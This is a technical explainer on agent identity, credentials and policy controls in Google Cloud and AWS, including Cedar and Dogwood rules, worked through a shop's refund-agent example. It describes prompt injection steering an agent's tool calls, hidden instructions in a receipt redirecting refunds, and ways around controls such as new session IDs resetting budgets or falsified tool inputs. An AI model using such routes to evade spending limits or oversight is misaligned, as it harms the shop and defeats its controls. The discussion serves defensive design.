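Google's version is called Agent Identity. If the shop's developer requests it when deploying the refund agent, Google gives the agent a name in the format of SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard for identifying programs. The refund agent's name might look like this:

`spiffe://agents.global.org-555000111222.system.id.goog/resources/aiplatform/projects/4400112233/locations/europe-west1/reasoningEngines/refund-agent`

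The part before "/resources" is the trust domain, which here identifies the shop's organization. The rest gives the service, project, location and agent. An administrator can grant this one agent access to the order database by using the same name in an IAM policy, where it begins with `principal://`. For projects outside an organization, Google Cloud's overview puts "proj-" in the trust domain, while its page on Agent Runtime has "project-", so copying the name from the deployed agent is safer than typing it from the instructions.

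Anyone can claim a name, so the agent also needs proof that the name is its own. Google installs an X.509 certificate, which is a signed file that links the name to a public key. The agent holds the matching private key. Each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

To look up order 4417, the agent requests an access token that Google binds to this certificate. The agent then connects over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Google accepts the token only with the certificate it is bound to, so a thief who copies the token can't use it from another computer without the agent's private key.

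The agent's mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so Google adds a second method to protect tokens in requests that go beyond its Agent Gateway. With this method, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the sender signs a short proof for each request with a private key. Developers can turn off the default protection with one setting, for example to let several agents share a token, but Google strongly discourages this because a stolen token would then work elsewhere.

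The refund itself needs a different credential, because the payment company is outside Google Cloud. For such services, Google has a store called Agent Identity auth manager. It holds keys and also tokens from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. Suppose a support clerk wants the agent to read cases in the shop's ticket system:

1. An administrator registers the ticket system in the auth manager.
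2. The auth manager opens a window where the clerk signs in and consents.
3. The auth manager stores the clerk's token.
4. The agent proves its identity to the auth manager and retrieves the token.

The administrator can see which users have given the agent access and can revoke that access. But the binding to a certificate covers only the Google Cloud tokens used to reach the shop's order records, not the payment company's ordinary API key. An attacker who copies that key after the agent retrieves it can use it from anywhere until the payment company cancels it.

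Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* reports that Google made Agent Identity generally available on Agent Runtime at its Next '26 conference, while the auth manager was still in preview. Google's sample code for Agent Runtime still uses a beta version of the programming interface. Google Cloud's overview now also lists Cloud Run and Google Kubernetes Engine, two services for running software, as supporting the identities.

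### What the identity is attached to

An agent with its own identity starts with access to a model and to its own logs, metrics, sessions and memories. This access is much narrower than the default role that let agents read every file in a project. The developer can create the identity before uploading any code, so the administrator can set the permissions before the agent runs.

Google also lets administrators grant a role to every agent in a project or organization at once. It suggests doing this for common needs, such as logging and model access, and granting access to data separately. Granting roles this way can bring back some of the shared access that separate identities were meant to end. One role that Google suggests for all agents covers sessions and memory, and Google's description does not limit it to each agent's own. Before granting that role across the project, the shop should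 check whether it would let the marketing agent read refund conversations.

The identity belongs to the deployed resource, not to the code inside it. If the shop deletes the refund agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new name and none of the old permissions. This prevents a replacement from inheriting access by accident, but refunds stop until an administrator grants the roles again. The old grants stay in the policy, inactive, until someone removes them.

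An agent keeps its identity when it is updated, even if the update replaces all of its code. The contractor in Shparaga and Hasson's attack had permission only to update an agent, but could use an update to gain the agent's access. If the refund agent had a separate identity, its access could be limited to what it needs, so the contractor would gain less.

### Workload identities and IAM for Agents on AWS

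AgentCore Identity, AWS's service for agent credentials, keeps a directory of agents that can include those running outside AWS. Each entry is a workload identity, which AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes as a stable reference point that an agent keeps wherever it runs. An agent keeps the same identity whether it uses an IAM role for AWS resources, an OAuth token for an outside service or an API key for a tool.

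The workload identity does not replace the role, so agents that share a role still share its permissions. AWS's guidance on how companies' practices mature reflects this by placing a dedicated role for each agent at the second level and the central directory at the third.

The service's token vault encrypts stored credentials and restricts each one to specific agents. According to AWS, an agent can retrieve a user's token only when it acts for that user. If two clerks connect their ticket accounts, the refund agent cannot use one clerk's token while working for the other.

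Companies can also stop agents from assuming access roles meant for staff. AWS recommends an organization-wide rule that denies this to any principal tagged as an agent. The rule depends on correct tags, so it would not stop an untagged agent.

IAM for Agents, the preview from December 2026, builds separate agent identities into IAM itself. Like Google, AWS uses SPIFFE. 林 explains that AWS's Security Token Service compares a running program's environment with an identity template, then issues short-lived credentials. The preview works with AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway and Amazon's Kubernetes service. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to as little as one hour. A company can manage the identities centrally across its AWS accounts.

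AWS has published a user guide for the preview, which is free to test in all its commercial regions. On December 2, KBY Technologies found that neither Amazon's briefing nor the press coverage it used gave prices, a date for general availability, or an explanation of how the new identities would relate to existing roles. 林's later report explains how AWS issues the credentials but does not settle those points. The relation to roles matters most for planning, because if an agent identity sits on top of a broad role, the agent can still do everything the role allows.

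Some customers don't want separate identities for their agents. When AWS introduced MCP servers that give coding agents access to its services, it said customers had asked for agents to work with their existing permissions, without a separate permissions model for AI. This saves work, but AWS also warns that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator credentials or even production roles. One of the servers can reach more than 15,000 AWS operations, so an agent using it with administrator credentials could make mistakes in nearly all of AWS.

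Microsoft's counterpart is Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in Entra, the company's identity service. Companies that use several clouds also need one provider to accept another's credentials. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how a program on AWS can exchange a token issued there for access through Entra. It says Amazon's EC2 virtual machines have no built-in source of suitable tokens and suggests workarounds, but AWS introduced a feature in November 2025 that issues signed identity tokens to programs on EC2. In the other direction, AWS accepts SPIFFE certificates and gives a role's credentials in return.

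### How much expiry limits a theft

That AWS feature, called outbound identity federation, lets a program prove its identity to an outside service without a stored password. The program requests a JWT from AWS and sends it to the service, which checks the signature against AWS's public keys. The issue and expiry times in AWS's published sample token are 15 minutes apart, but the sample request beside it specifies the default lifetime of five minutes.

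Suppose a thief copies this token at a random moment during its life. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to 15 minutes, so the average is 7.5 minutes. A key that the company replaces every 90 days would be useful for 45 days on average, or 8,640 times as long. The same calculation gives these figures for other credentials:

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left after theft |
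|---|---|---|
| AWS identity token, default | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| AWS sample token | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| AWS identity token, maximum | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| IAM for Agents certificate, default | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Google agent certificate | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Key replaced every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |

The figures for certificates assume that the thief also has the private key, without which a copied certificate is useless.

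These averages overstate how well expiry protects against a fast attack. The request that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and 99% of 15-minute tokens stolen at random would have at least that long left. Expiry helps more when the thief is slow. If finding and using a stolen token takes five minutes, a third of the tokens will already have expired, and a token in yesterday's log will no longer work. The token in the PocketOS case had been left in a file, so a 15-minute lifetime would probably have prevented that deletion.

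An outside service can also undo the benefit of a short-lived token. In the process AWS describes, the service accepts the JWT and then issues its own credentials, which may last longer. If the payment company's credentials lasted a day, a thief who exchanged a stolen token in its final minute would have access for another day. The shop therefore needs to know the lifetimes of both the token and the credentials. In AWS, administrators can set a maximum token lifetime and restrict which services a token may be intended for. The payment company should then reject a token meant for the courier, provided it checks the field that names the recipient.

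### Revoking access from an intruder

The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot get another token. An intruder inside the running agent can request a new one whenever the old one expires, which gives them 96 genuine tokens a day if each lasts 15 minutes. Google's certificate binding does not stop this, because the requests come from the correct environment with the correct certificate. A prompt injection can have much the same effect without a break-in, since the agent itself makes the attacker's requests.

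The owner then has to revoke the agent's access, which means ending it before the credentials expire. This is much easier with separate identities, because an administrator can block the refund agent without blocking anything else.

On Google Cloud, removing an agent's own roles may not remove all its access, because it could still have permissions granted to all agents in the project. A deny policy that names the agent is safer because it also overrides those group grants. Administrators should check the permissions listed in such a policy before relying on it. Google Cloud's sample deny policy includes a comment that it stops agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the permissions it lists are for creating IAM roles and deleting buckets. Agents under a copy of this policy could still create buckets if another policy allowed it.

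An explicit deny on the agent's role has a similar effect on AWS, but does not invalidate a JWT that the agent has already sent to an outside service. AWS's sample code for such a service checks the token's signature, issuer, recipient and expiry time, but does not check with AWS for later revocation. A blocked agent's last token would therefore remain valid for up to 15 minutes, and any credentials the service had issued in exchange could last longer. The shop would have to contact the payment company separately to cancel those credentials.

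Some systems support introspection, in which a service checks with the issuer whether a token is still valid. AWS offers both introspection and revocation for agents that sign in to its MCP server through OAuth, according to thenote.app's *OAuth support for the AWS MCP*. Introspection lets a service reject a revoked token before it expires, but each check adds a request and makes the service depend on the issuer being available.

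Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem. If a hijacked refund agent paid out $38 every minute for an hour, revoking its access would stop further payments but would not recover the $2,280 already paid.

### Jobs that outlast a token

An agent that runs for seven days on 15-minute tokens would need 672 of them. If one renewal in a thousand failed and the agent never retried, only about half of such jobs would finish. With one retry after each failure, fewer than one job in a thousand would be interrupted, assuming the failures are independent. Failures during an outage often aren't independent, so the software also needs to wait and try again later.

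AgentCore Identity renews users' delegated access tokens with refresh tokens, which last longer. When an outside service rejects an expired access token, the agent can use the refresh token in the vault to get a new access token and store it. The clerk does not have to sign in again, but the shop still has a long-lived credential to protect. Keeping it in the vault is safer than leaving it in a file the agent can read, because the vault limits who can use it and administrators can revoke it in one place.

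Renewing a credential should not keep an agent working after its authority has ended. If the clerk who started a job leaves the company, the shop should revoke the clerk's delegated access even though the job will stop. The refund agent should save its progress after each order so that another clerk can authorize the rest of the job without restarting it.

Retries can also cause harm. If the payment company rejects a refund because the token has expired, the agent can renew the token and safely send the request again. But if the connection breaks before an answer arrives, the refund may already have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. The shop should give each refund a unique number and reuse it in any retry, so that the payment company can recognize the duplicate and not pay again.

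### Identity without a decision about the request

An identity shows who is making a request, but not whether the request should be allowed. The refund agent could have its own SPIFFE name, a fresh certificate and a token that no thief can use, and still send $38 to someone who is owed nothing. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, director of applied science in AWS Identity, as saying at AWS's 2026 conference that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." A separate identity lets the owner assign permissions to that agent, but the owner still has to decide what they are.

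Several companies sell products for that decision. Descope, one of them, argues that Google's system shows which agent is calling and what it can reach in Google Cloud, but leaves the customer to decide what the agent may do in the customer's own application, for which user and with whose approval. With Descope's product, a tool must exchange the user's token for a narrower one before it contacts a service, and Descope checks the user's role, the agent and the requested scope before allowing the exchange. If a trainee clerk may read orders but not issue refunds, an agent working for that clerk would get a token for reading orders but be refused one for refunds.

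This improves on giving the agent one fixed role for every user. But permissions are still granted by scope, such as reading or writing customer records. A token scoped for refunds would let the agent refund $38 or $3,800 unless something else checked the amount.

Descope's instructions also weaken the protection of the user's token by placing it in the agent's session data, where every tool can read it and a compromised tool could copy it. The guide says the SPIFFE identity needs no configuration and tells developers to deploy the agent with a service account, but Google's instructions require developers to request Agent Identity explicitly. An agent deployed as Descope describes would therefore probably run under the service account, without the separate identity that Descope praises.

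To limit a refund to the price of the order, software has to compare the amount in the tool call with the price in the order record. The agent's certificate contains neither value, and a token issued before the customer writes in cannot contain the refund amount.

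## Rules on single tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AgentCore Policy) can check the amount in a refund call against the owner's rules before the refund goes through. It became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### The case for rules outside the model

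*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a May 2026 post on the AWS Security Blog, starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee what a language model will decide. A model can invent a harmful action or follow instructions from a prompt injection. AWS concludes that a secure design should treat the model as untrusted. Other software has to carry out the model's tool calls, so a check at that point works regardless of why the model made them.

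AWS considers the alternatives weaker. Instructions in the prompt and safety training act on the model itself, so a prompt injection can get around them. A fixed workflow is predictable but lacks the flexibility that makes an agent useful. People who have to approve every step get tired of it. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but the rules are then scattered across many programs and hard to audit.

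Written rules failed to prevent the PocketOS deletion, which supports the argument against relying on the prompt. The argument against checks in tool code is less convincing for a small shop. A limit inside the payment tool covers every refund made with that tool, even if the call bypasses the gateway, and the shop has to audit only the refund agent's three tools. Central rules are more useful to a company with hundreds of agents and thousands of tools, though a shop can use them alongside checks in tool code.

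### From tool call to decision

The gateway turns each tool call into a request with four parts. The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the context holds the tool's input values. The resource is the gateway, not the order or payment that the tool will affect. In the cracked kettle example, the action would be the refund tool and the context would contain the amount, 38.

A policy engine then evaluates the request against rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Each rule is either a permit or a forbid. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar, like IAM, denies a call unless a permit matches, and any matching forbid overrides every permit.

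The order of the rules makes no difference. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an engine with no rules denies everything. A forbid rule can include an "unless" exception, but this only stops the forbid from applying. The call still needs a permit rule.

The gateway generates a schema, a list of valid names and data types, from the tools' published definitions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and each declared input becomes a field that rules can test. Rules can also test claims in the caller's token, such as a username or role, and, according to the authoring guide, the current time. Rules cannot look anything up in a database.

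The gateway also uses the rules to shorten the list of tools it shows the agent. It leaves out any tool that the rules would block for every input. The refund agent's list would include the refund tool, because the rules allow some refunds, but not a tool for deleting orders.

### AWS's refund rule

In AWS's example, only a user called John can process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The Cedar version is a permit rule with these conditions, all of which have to hold:

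| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` | The caller signed in through OAuth |
| `action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"` | The call is to the refund tool |
| `resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."` | The call came through this particular gateway |
| `principal.hasTag("username")` | The caller's token contains a username |
| `principal.getTag("username") == "John"` | The username is John |
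| `context.input.amount < 500` | The amount is below 500 |

If this is the engine's only rule, four calls come out as follows:

| Call | Cedar's decision | Decision the requirement calls for | Reason for Cedar's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, $120 | Allow | Allow | All six conditions hold |
| John, $500 | Deny | Allow | 500 is not less than 500 |
| John, $700 | Deny | Deny | 700 is not less than 500 |
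| Another user, $120 | Deny | Deny | The username is not John |

Cedar wrongly denies the $500 refund because the code tests for less than 500, while the requirement includes 500. In April 2026, the explanation below the code on AWS's page also described the limit as "less than $500", which contradicted the requirement on the same page. Changing `<` to `<=` would fix the rule.

The error is small, but it shows how a rule can change when someone translates it into code. Another AWS example has a larger mismatch. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, an insurance company wants to stop policyholders from seeing a summary of all claims. The code does this correctly, but a later description reverses the rule, giving access only to members of the policyholder group. A reviewer who checked only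 the description would have approved the opposite of what the company wanted.

Translating a rule into Cedar also requires decisions that the original wording leaves open. "Refunds are limited to $500" could apply to each payment, each order or each day, and the Cedar rule applies it to each call. The limit also depends on the unit. AWS's refund tutorial defines the amount as a whole number of dollars, which doesn't allow a refund of $38.50. If the shop switched to cents and left the rule unchanged, the highest refund would be $4.99.

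Tests can miss such errors if they don't include the limit itself. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* allows refunds of less than $1,000 and tests refunds of $500 and $2,000. Jinno (2025), in *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, ran the same test on the preview version and got the expected results. Both refunds would have produced the same results with `<=`. The shop should test one dollar below the limit, the limit itself and one dollar above.

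In Jinno's test, the agent's side received the error "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies". This means that no permit matched, but it doesn't reveal the limit or which condition failed. An attacker therefore learns less from the error, but an honest agent cannot tell the customer whether the amount was too high or the clerk lacked permission. The shop could instruct the agent to pass such cases to a person.

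### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar has no loops, so evaluating a rule always finishes, and in common cases the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the input. Evaluation cannot change stored data or anything else. According to the HKU SPACE repost, it adds less than a millisecond of delay.

These restrictions also make the rules possible to analyze. A rule in an ordinary programming language can loop, call other programs or depend on something that changes between runs, so testers usually have to try examples. A Cedar rule is a finite combination of comparisons that software can translate into a mathematical formula. A tool called Cedar Analysis can then prove statements about every possible request. AWS gives several examples of errors that it finds:

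- **A rule that can never apply.** A permit requires the customer to be in both the gold tier and the platinum tier. Its author meant to write "or".
- **A rule that always applies.** A permit for bulk discounts requires an order of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.
- **Rules that cancel each other out.** A permit lets gold customers process refunds below $100, but a forbid blocks gold and platinum customers from refunds below $500. The forbid wins, so the permit has no effect.

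Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

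This works only for questions that someone can state in terms of the rules. Cedar Analysis could show that `<= 500` allows more than `< 500`, but not which one the shop wants.

### Writing rules in plain English

Owners can also describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar version. Software checks the draft against the schema to ensure that the rule refers only to real tools and inputs, then runs Cedar Analysis. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says this analysis looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Any errors found are used to correct the draft.

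These checks could catch a wrong tool name in the refund rule. AWS's sample has two underscores in the name, `RefundTool__process_refund`, but its schema page has three. If the real name has three, the schema check will reject a rule with two, because no such tool exists. The checks would miss the error in the limit, because a rule that allows refunds below $500 is neither always true nor impossible to satisfy.

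Clear wording reduces the risk. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends specifying who may act, with which tool and under what conditions, and replacing words like "reasonable" with numbers. Its refund example uses "less than $500", which matches the code exactly. The guide also warns against mixing "and" and "or" without brackets. If the shop allows refunds "when the parcel is late or the item is broken and a clerk has approved", it is unclear whether a refund for a late parcel needs approval.

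Jinno tried the feature by asking it to let the agent view orders but not create or update them. The draft had a permit rule for viewing and a forbid rule for the rest. Jinno found the feature convenient for first drafts but was unsure how complex a request it could handle.

When an owner adds a rule, AWS analyzes it together with the engine's existing rules, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. By default, AWS rejects the new rule if the analysis flags anything. Owners can turn off the analysis and keep only the schema check. This lets them add a rule the analysis would flag, such as a deliberate ban on every refund, but it also lets through mistakes the analysis would have caught.

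The shop can test a rule on live traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a log-only mode for single rules, which works like Google's dry-run mode. If the shop wanted to forbid refunds above $300, the metric `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` would count the calls that the new rule would have blocked. A count of zero is reassuring only if customers asked for refunds above $300 during the trial.

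A whole engine has a similar setting, which takes precedence. If an administrator leaves the engine in log-only mode, none of its rules block anything, even those with the status "ACTIVE". The shop should therefore finish each trial by sending a call that the gateway ought to refuse.

### Custom code before and after Cedar

Some of the values that Cedar checks come from the agent. AWS notes that the model cannot change a customer's tier if the tier comes from a signed token, but that the model writes the tool's inputs. One AWS sample rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the tool call. An agent under an attacker's influence could give yesterday's date for an order from last year, and the rule would not block the refund.

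The gateway can run custom programs, which AWS calls interceptors, to supply more reliable values. They run on AWS Lambda, a service for small programs. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub, the request interceptor runs first, then Cedar, then the tool, and finally the response interceptor. The interceptors can do things that Cedar does not. The request interceptor can query databases and change the call, and the response interceptor can remove private details from the answer.

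Because the request interceptor runs before Cedar checks the tool call, a shop can limit a refund to the price of the order. The interceptor could look up order 4417, find a price of $38 and add it to the tool call. A Cedar rule could then allow the refund only if `context.input.amount <= context.input.orderPrice`. The tool's definition would probably have to include `orderPrice`, because Cedar checks rules against that definition. That would let the agent fill in the field itself, so the interceptor must always overwrite it.

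The custom code needs as much care as the rules. In the insurance example, an interceptor adds the user's region so that Cedar can stop European users from opening individual claims. The sample code sets the region to "UNKNOWN" for anyone missing from the list of users. If the Cedar rule forbids access only for "EU", a European user missing from the list can open the claims. A rule that permits only known regions would avoid this.

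In another test, described in *Everything is Under Control*, mgbec combined Cedar rules with an interceptor that limited each user's hourly calls. mgbec writes that the limiter ran only after Cedar had approved a call, the reverse of AWS's order. If the interceptor runs first, calls that Cedar later denies also count toward the user's limit, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden tool could lock its user out of the permitted ones.

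mgbec also found that AWS's command for updating a gateway replaces the whole configuration. An update that attached the rules but did not repeat the interceptor settings removed the interceptor. If the refund shop did this, its agent could supply any order price it liked, and refunds would continue without an obvious error. Recreating a gateway causes a more visible failure. The new gateway has a new identifier, so permits that name the old one stop matching and Cedar denies the calls.

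Cedar is better suited to emergencies because an owner can add a forbid rule without deploying new code, and the rule takes effect within a few seconds. To stop a hijacked refund agent, the shop could forbid its refund tool while leaving order lookups available.

### Access to agents' memories

The shop might want its agent to remember earlier conversations so customers do not have to repeat themselves. But one customer must not be able to make the agent retrieve another's history. AWS extended Cedar rules to agent memory on August 28, 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) says owners can write rules for 12 memory operations.

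Each stored conversation belongs to an `actorId`, and the customer's token has a field called `sub` that identifies the person who signed in. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* gives this as the main condition:

`context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")`

If a prompt injection makes the agent ask for another customer's history, the gateway denies the request because the `actorId` does not match the token. This is stronger protection than the $500 limit, since the model can write any `actorId` but cannot change the token. IAM alone could not make this comparison, because a customer who signs in through OAuth is not an IAM principal.

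The rule does not suit every operation. A request to list a customer's conversations includes an `actorId`, but a request for a single memory record includes only identifiers for the memory store and the record. AWS warns that the system can accept a rule that tests a missing field and then deny the request. Owners can make a rule first test whether the field is present, in which case the rule does not apply when the field is missing. If the rule is a permit, the request is still denied unless another permit matches. If it is a forbid, the request could be allowed.

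Cedar rules do not cover operations that create, change or delete several records at once, because the engine cannot evaluate each record separately. IAM can only allow or deny these batch operations as a whole. The shop should deny them to the refund agent, which handles one customer at a time.

Existing systems may also need changes. If the shop stored its conversations under its own customer numbers, those numbers would not match `sub`, and every customer would lose access to their history. AWS suggests adding the customer number to the token or separating customers by the part of the memory store that holds their records.

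### Harm that passes the rules

**Calls outside the gateway.** AgentCore Policy covers only traffic that goes through the gateway, so the shop has to close the other routes. For example, it can keep the payment company's key with the tool behind the gateway, where the agent cannot read it. The tool should also accept calls only from the gateway. The gateway should also require sign-in. AWS's tutorial creates one that does not, so anyone with its address can call it, and AWS advises against this in production.

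Cedar rules can check a tool's name and inputs but not its effects, so they can miss what a tool does beyond its description. Suppose the shop later adds a tool called `cancel_order`, which automatically refunds the customer. A limit on the refund tool would not apply to it, and the agent could return $2,000 by canceling an order. Someone who knows what `cancel_order` does has to write a separate rule for it.

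Tools that accept free text are even harder to control with rules. In AWS's insurance agent example, one such tool turns a question into a database query, and a rule cannot reliably determine which records the query will return. Another AWS service, Lake Formation, therefore limits the rows and columns that the user's role can read, and these limits apply however the model words the query.

**Calls that are each permitted can add up to harm.** John can send ten permitted refunds of $499, for a total of $4,990, because Cedar evaluates each call separately and has no record of earlier ones. AWS's newer policy language, Dogwood, adds rules that take earlier calls in the session into account. Calls to different tools can also cause harm in combination. The refund agent is allowed to look up orders and write to customers, so it could look up one customer's address and send it to another. A rule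 that covers only one of these tools would not detect this, since each call looks ordinary on its own.

### Google's Agent Gateway

Google's Agent Gateway is a comparable checkpoint that covers more kinds of traffic. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one mode for requests from outside programs to agents and another for requests from agents to tools, other agents and APIs anywhere. By default, Identity-Aware Proxy checks the agent's identity and permissions. Hemrajani listed the proxy's support for agents as a preview at Next '26.

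Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains that one policy can contain both allow and deny rules, and that deny overrides allow, as forbid overrides permit in Cedar. The shop could allow its agent to use the refund tool and deny it every tool that deletes records. But the listed conditions cover only attributes such as the tool's name, the server that offers it and whether the tool's description marks it as destructive. They do not cover the tool's input values, so these policies cannot cap a refund at $500.

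Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* says that Agent Gateway can pass authorization decisions to custom engines. A shop that wants to cap refunds could use such an engine to check the amount, but it would have to build and maintain the engine itself. Google's semantic governance policies may also be able to catch an oversized refund.

The labels for read-only and destructive tools are only as accurate as the tools' descriptions, and some tools may have no labels. The sample condition in Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* treats a tool without a read-only label as not read-only, so an allow rule with that condition does not cover the tool. A deny rule that treated tools without a "destructive" label as not destructive would not block an unlabeled deletion tool. Google Cloud recommends using specific tool names, which avoids relying on the labels.

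Like Amazon's gateway, Google's does not cover calls that bypass it. According to Google, the gateway's agent-to-anywhere mode handles all outbound requests, but only from agents whose developers have configured them to use it.

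## Rules on sequences of actions with Dogwood and AWS Greenlight

AWS's sample rule checks each refund separately, so John's agent could issue 40 refunds of $499 each, totaling $19,960. AWS has two products for rules that also take earlier calls into account. Dogwood, an open-source policy language, lets owners write conditions about what has already happened in a session. AWS Greenlight helps draft rules and checks whether any sequence of tool calls could break them.

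### A running budget

Dogwood extends Cedar, and every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood, so the shop can keep its existing rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the policy engine records the events of each session and checks the new conditions against that history on every call.

The engine records three kinds of event: a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool completes the call successfully, and an error event when a rule denies the call or the tool fails.

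AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that caps the total of an agent's bank transfers. Adapted to give the refund agent a budget of $2,000 in any 24 hours, it looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum paid for (paid: Long), (t: Timepoint).
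      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: paid
        } && tp(t)))) == spent
    && spent > 2000
};
```

The `sum` expression adds up the refunds requested in this session over the past 24 hours, including the one awaiting a decision. `tp(t)` ties each amount to a point in time, so two refunds of $499 count separately. If the total is above $2,000, the forbid applies:

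| Refund | Total including this refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First, $499 | $499 | Allow |
| Second, $499 | $998 | Allow |
| Third, $499 | $1,497 | Allow |
| Fourth, $499 | $1,996 | Allow |
| Fifth, $499 | $2,495 | Deny |

AWS's version uses `>=` instead of `>`, so it would also deny a refund that brought the total to exactly $2,000. The shop still needs its $500 permit.

The choice between `::request` and `::response` determines which refunds count toward the limit. With `::response`, the sum would include only completed refunds, so an agent that sent all 40 requests at once could get them approved before the first refund was complete. InfoQ (2026) warns that agents do make calls in parallel, and that a rule that looks correct for sequential calls can fail when calls overlap. With `::request`, the sum also includes refunds that the payment company rejected. If the agent retries a failed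 $499 refund, the engine counts $998, so an honest agent can run out of budget on a day when the payment company has technical problems.

### New sessions reset the budget

The budget applies to a policy session, which is a series of calls with the same session ID. The program that calls the gateway creates this ID and sends it with each call. An agent can't avoid the budget by leaving the ID out, because the call then fails. But if the program sends a new ID, the engine starts a new history with a total of zero.

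An agent that started a new session after every fourth refund would therefore spend $1,996 per session. After ten sessions, it would have issued all 40 refunds and spent $19,960, the same as without a budget. AWS acknowledges this and says that a limit on the number of calls in a session is "not a security control against a determined caller".

The shop can make this harder by having its own software set the session ID, so that the model can't change it. A prompt injection could then change what the agent asks for but not which session the request belongs to. However, new sessions also begin for ordinary reasons. If each customer conversation is a session, ten dishonest customers each get a separate budget. Changing a temporal policy also starts new sessions, because AWS ends the open ones when their history no longer fits the rules. The new sessions have no history, so an administrator who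 edited the budget rule at noon would give the agent a second budget for the day.

A temporal condition also cannot look back more than 24 hours, so an agent that ran for a week in one session could spend roughly $14,000.

The shop therefore needs to keep its overall limit somewhere else, such as in the payment tool, which can store one total for all sessions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced temporal policies and rate limiting on the gateway, and promised "cost ceilings that hold regardless of agent behavior". A limit on the number of calls is less precise than a budget, since ten refunds could cost $100 or $4,990. The session budget still helps prevent accidental overspending, because an agent stuck in a loop would normally keep the same session ID.

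### Approvals and earlier results

Dogwood can also require one action before another. In an AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. For refunds, the condition could be:

```
formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ApprovalTool___approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
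    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
```

Each line is necessary. Without the order number, the agent could use an approval for order 4417 to refund order 4418. Without `output.approved: true`, the rule would allow a refund even after a clerk refused it, because the approval tool completes successfully whether the answer is yes or no.

The agent could still use the approval more than once during the hour. AWS therefore has a stricter pattern, which permits an action only if the agent has not completed it since the last approval. Requiring two approvals is harder because, as AWS notes, Dogwood can count approvals but cannot check whether they came from different people. One clerk could therefore approve the same refund twice.

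A rule can also compare a call with the result of an earlier one. AWS uses this to let an agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned in the same session. The shop could write a similar rule that allows refunds only to the card that the order lookup returned. If a hidden instruction in a customer's receipt led the agent to try to refund a new card, the gateway would deny the call. The rule takes the card number from the shop's records, which the customer can't change. A similar rule could require the amount of a full refund to equal the price in the order record. Cedar alone needs custom code for this check. Partial refunds would need another rule.

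Denied calls can also trigger a rule. If the gateway refuses a $700 refund, the shop could block all refunds in that session for the next few minutes, which would slow an attacker who then tries smaller amounts. But the engine records failed and denied calls as the same kind of event, so an error at the payment company would also block refunds.

All these conditions depend on the agent waiting for results. AWS records a response shortly after the tool finishes, so an agent that sends a refund immediately after requesting approval may be denied even though the clerk approved it.

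### The cost of keeping a history

Dogwood has to store events, and InfoQ reports that a decision can take longer as the event log grows. Cedar's automated analysis also doesn't work on rules with temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Cedar Analysis can prove that a change to the $500 limit makes it more permissive, but it can't prove this for a change to the $2,000 budget.

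This makes mistakes harder to find, although owners can still try a temporal rule in log-only mode. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how they can also describe the rule in plain English and get a draft in Dogwood. For the refund budget, whoever reviews the draft would need to check whether it uses `request` or `response`.

A policy engine can hold 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators. The gateway and its targets must be in the same AWS account and region. If calls pass through a server that the shop runs, that server must forward a token that AWS uses to connect the calls in a session. Otherwise, AWS cannot enforce the temporal rules on them.

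### How Greenlight drafts and checks rules

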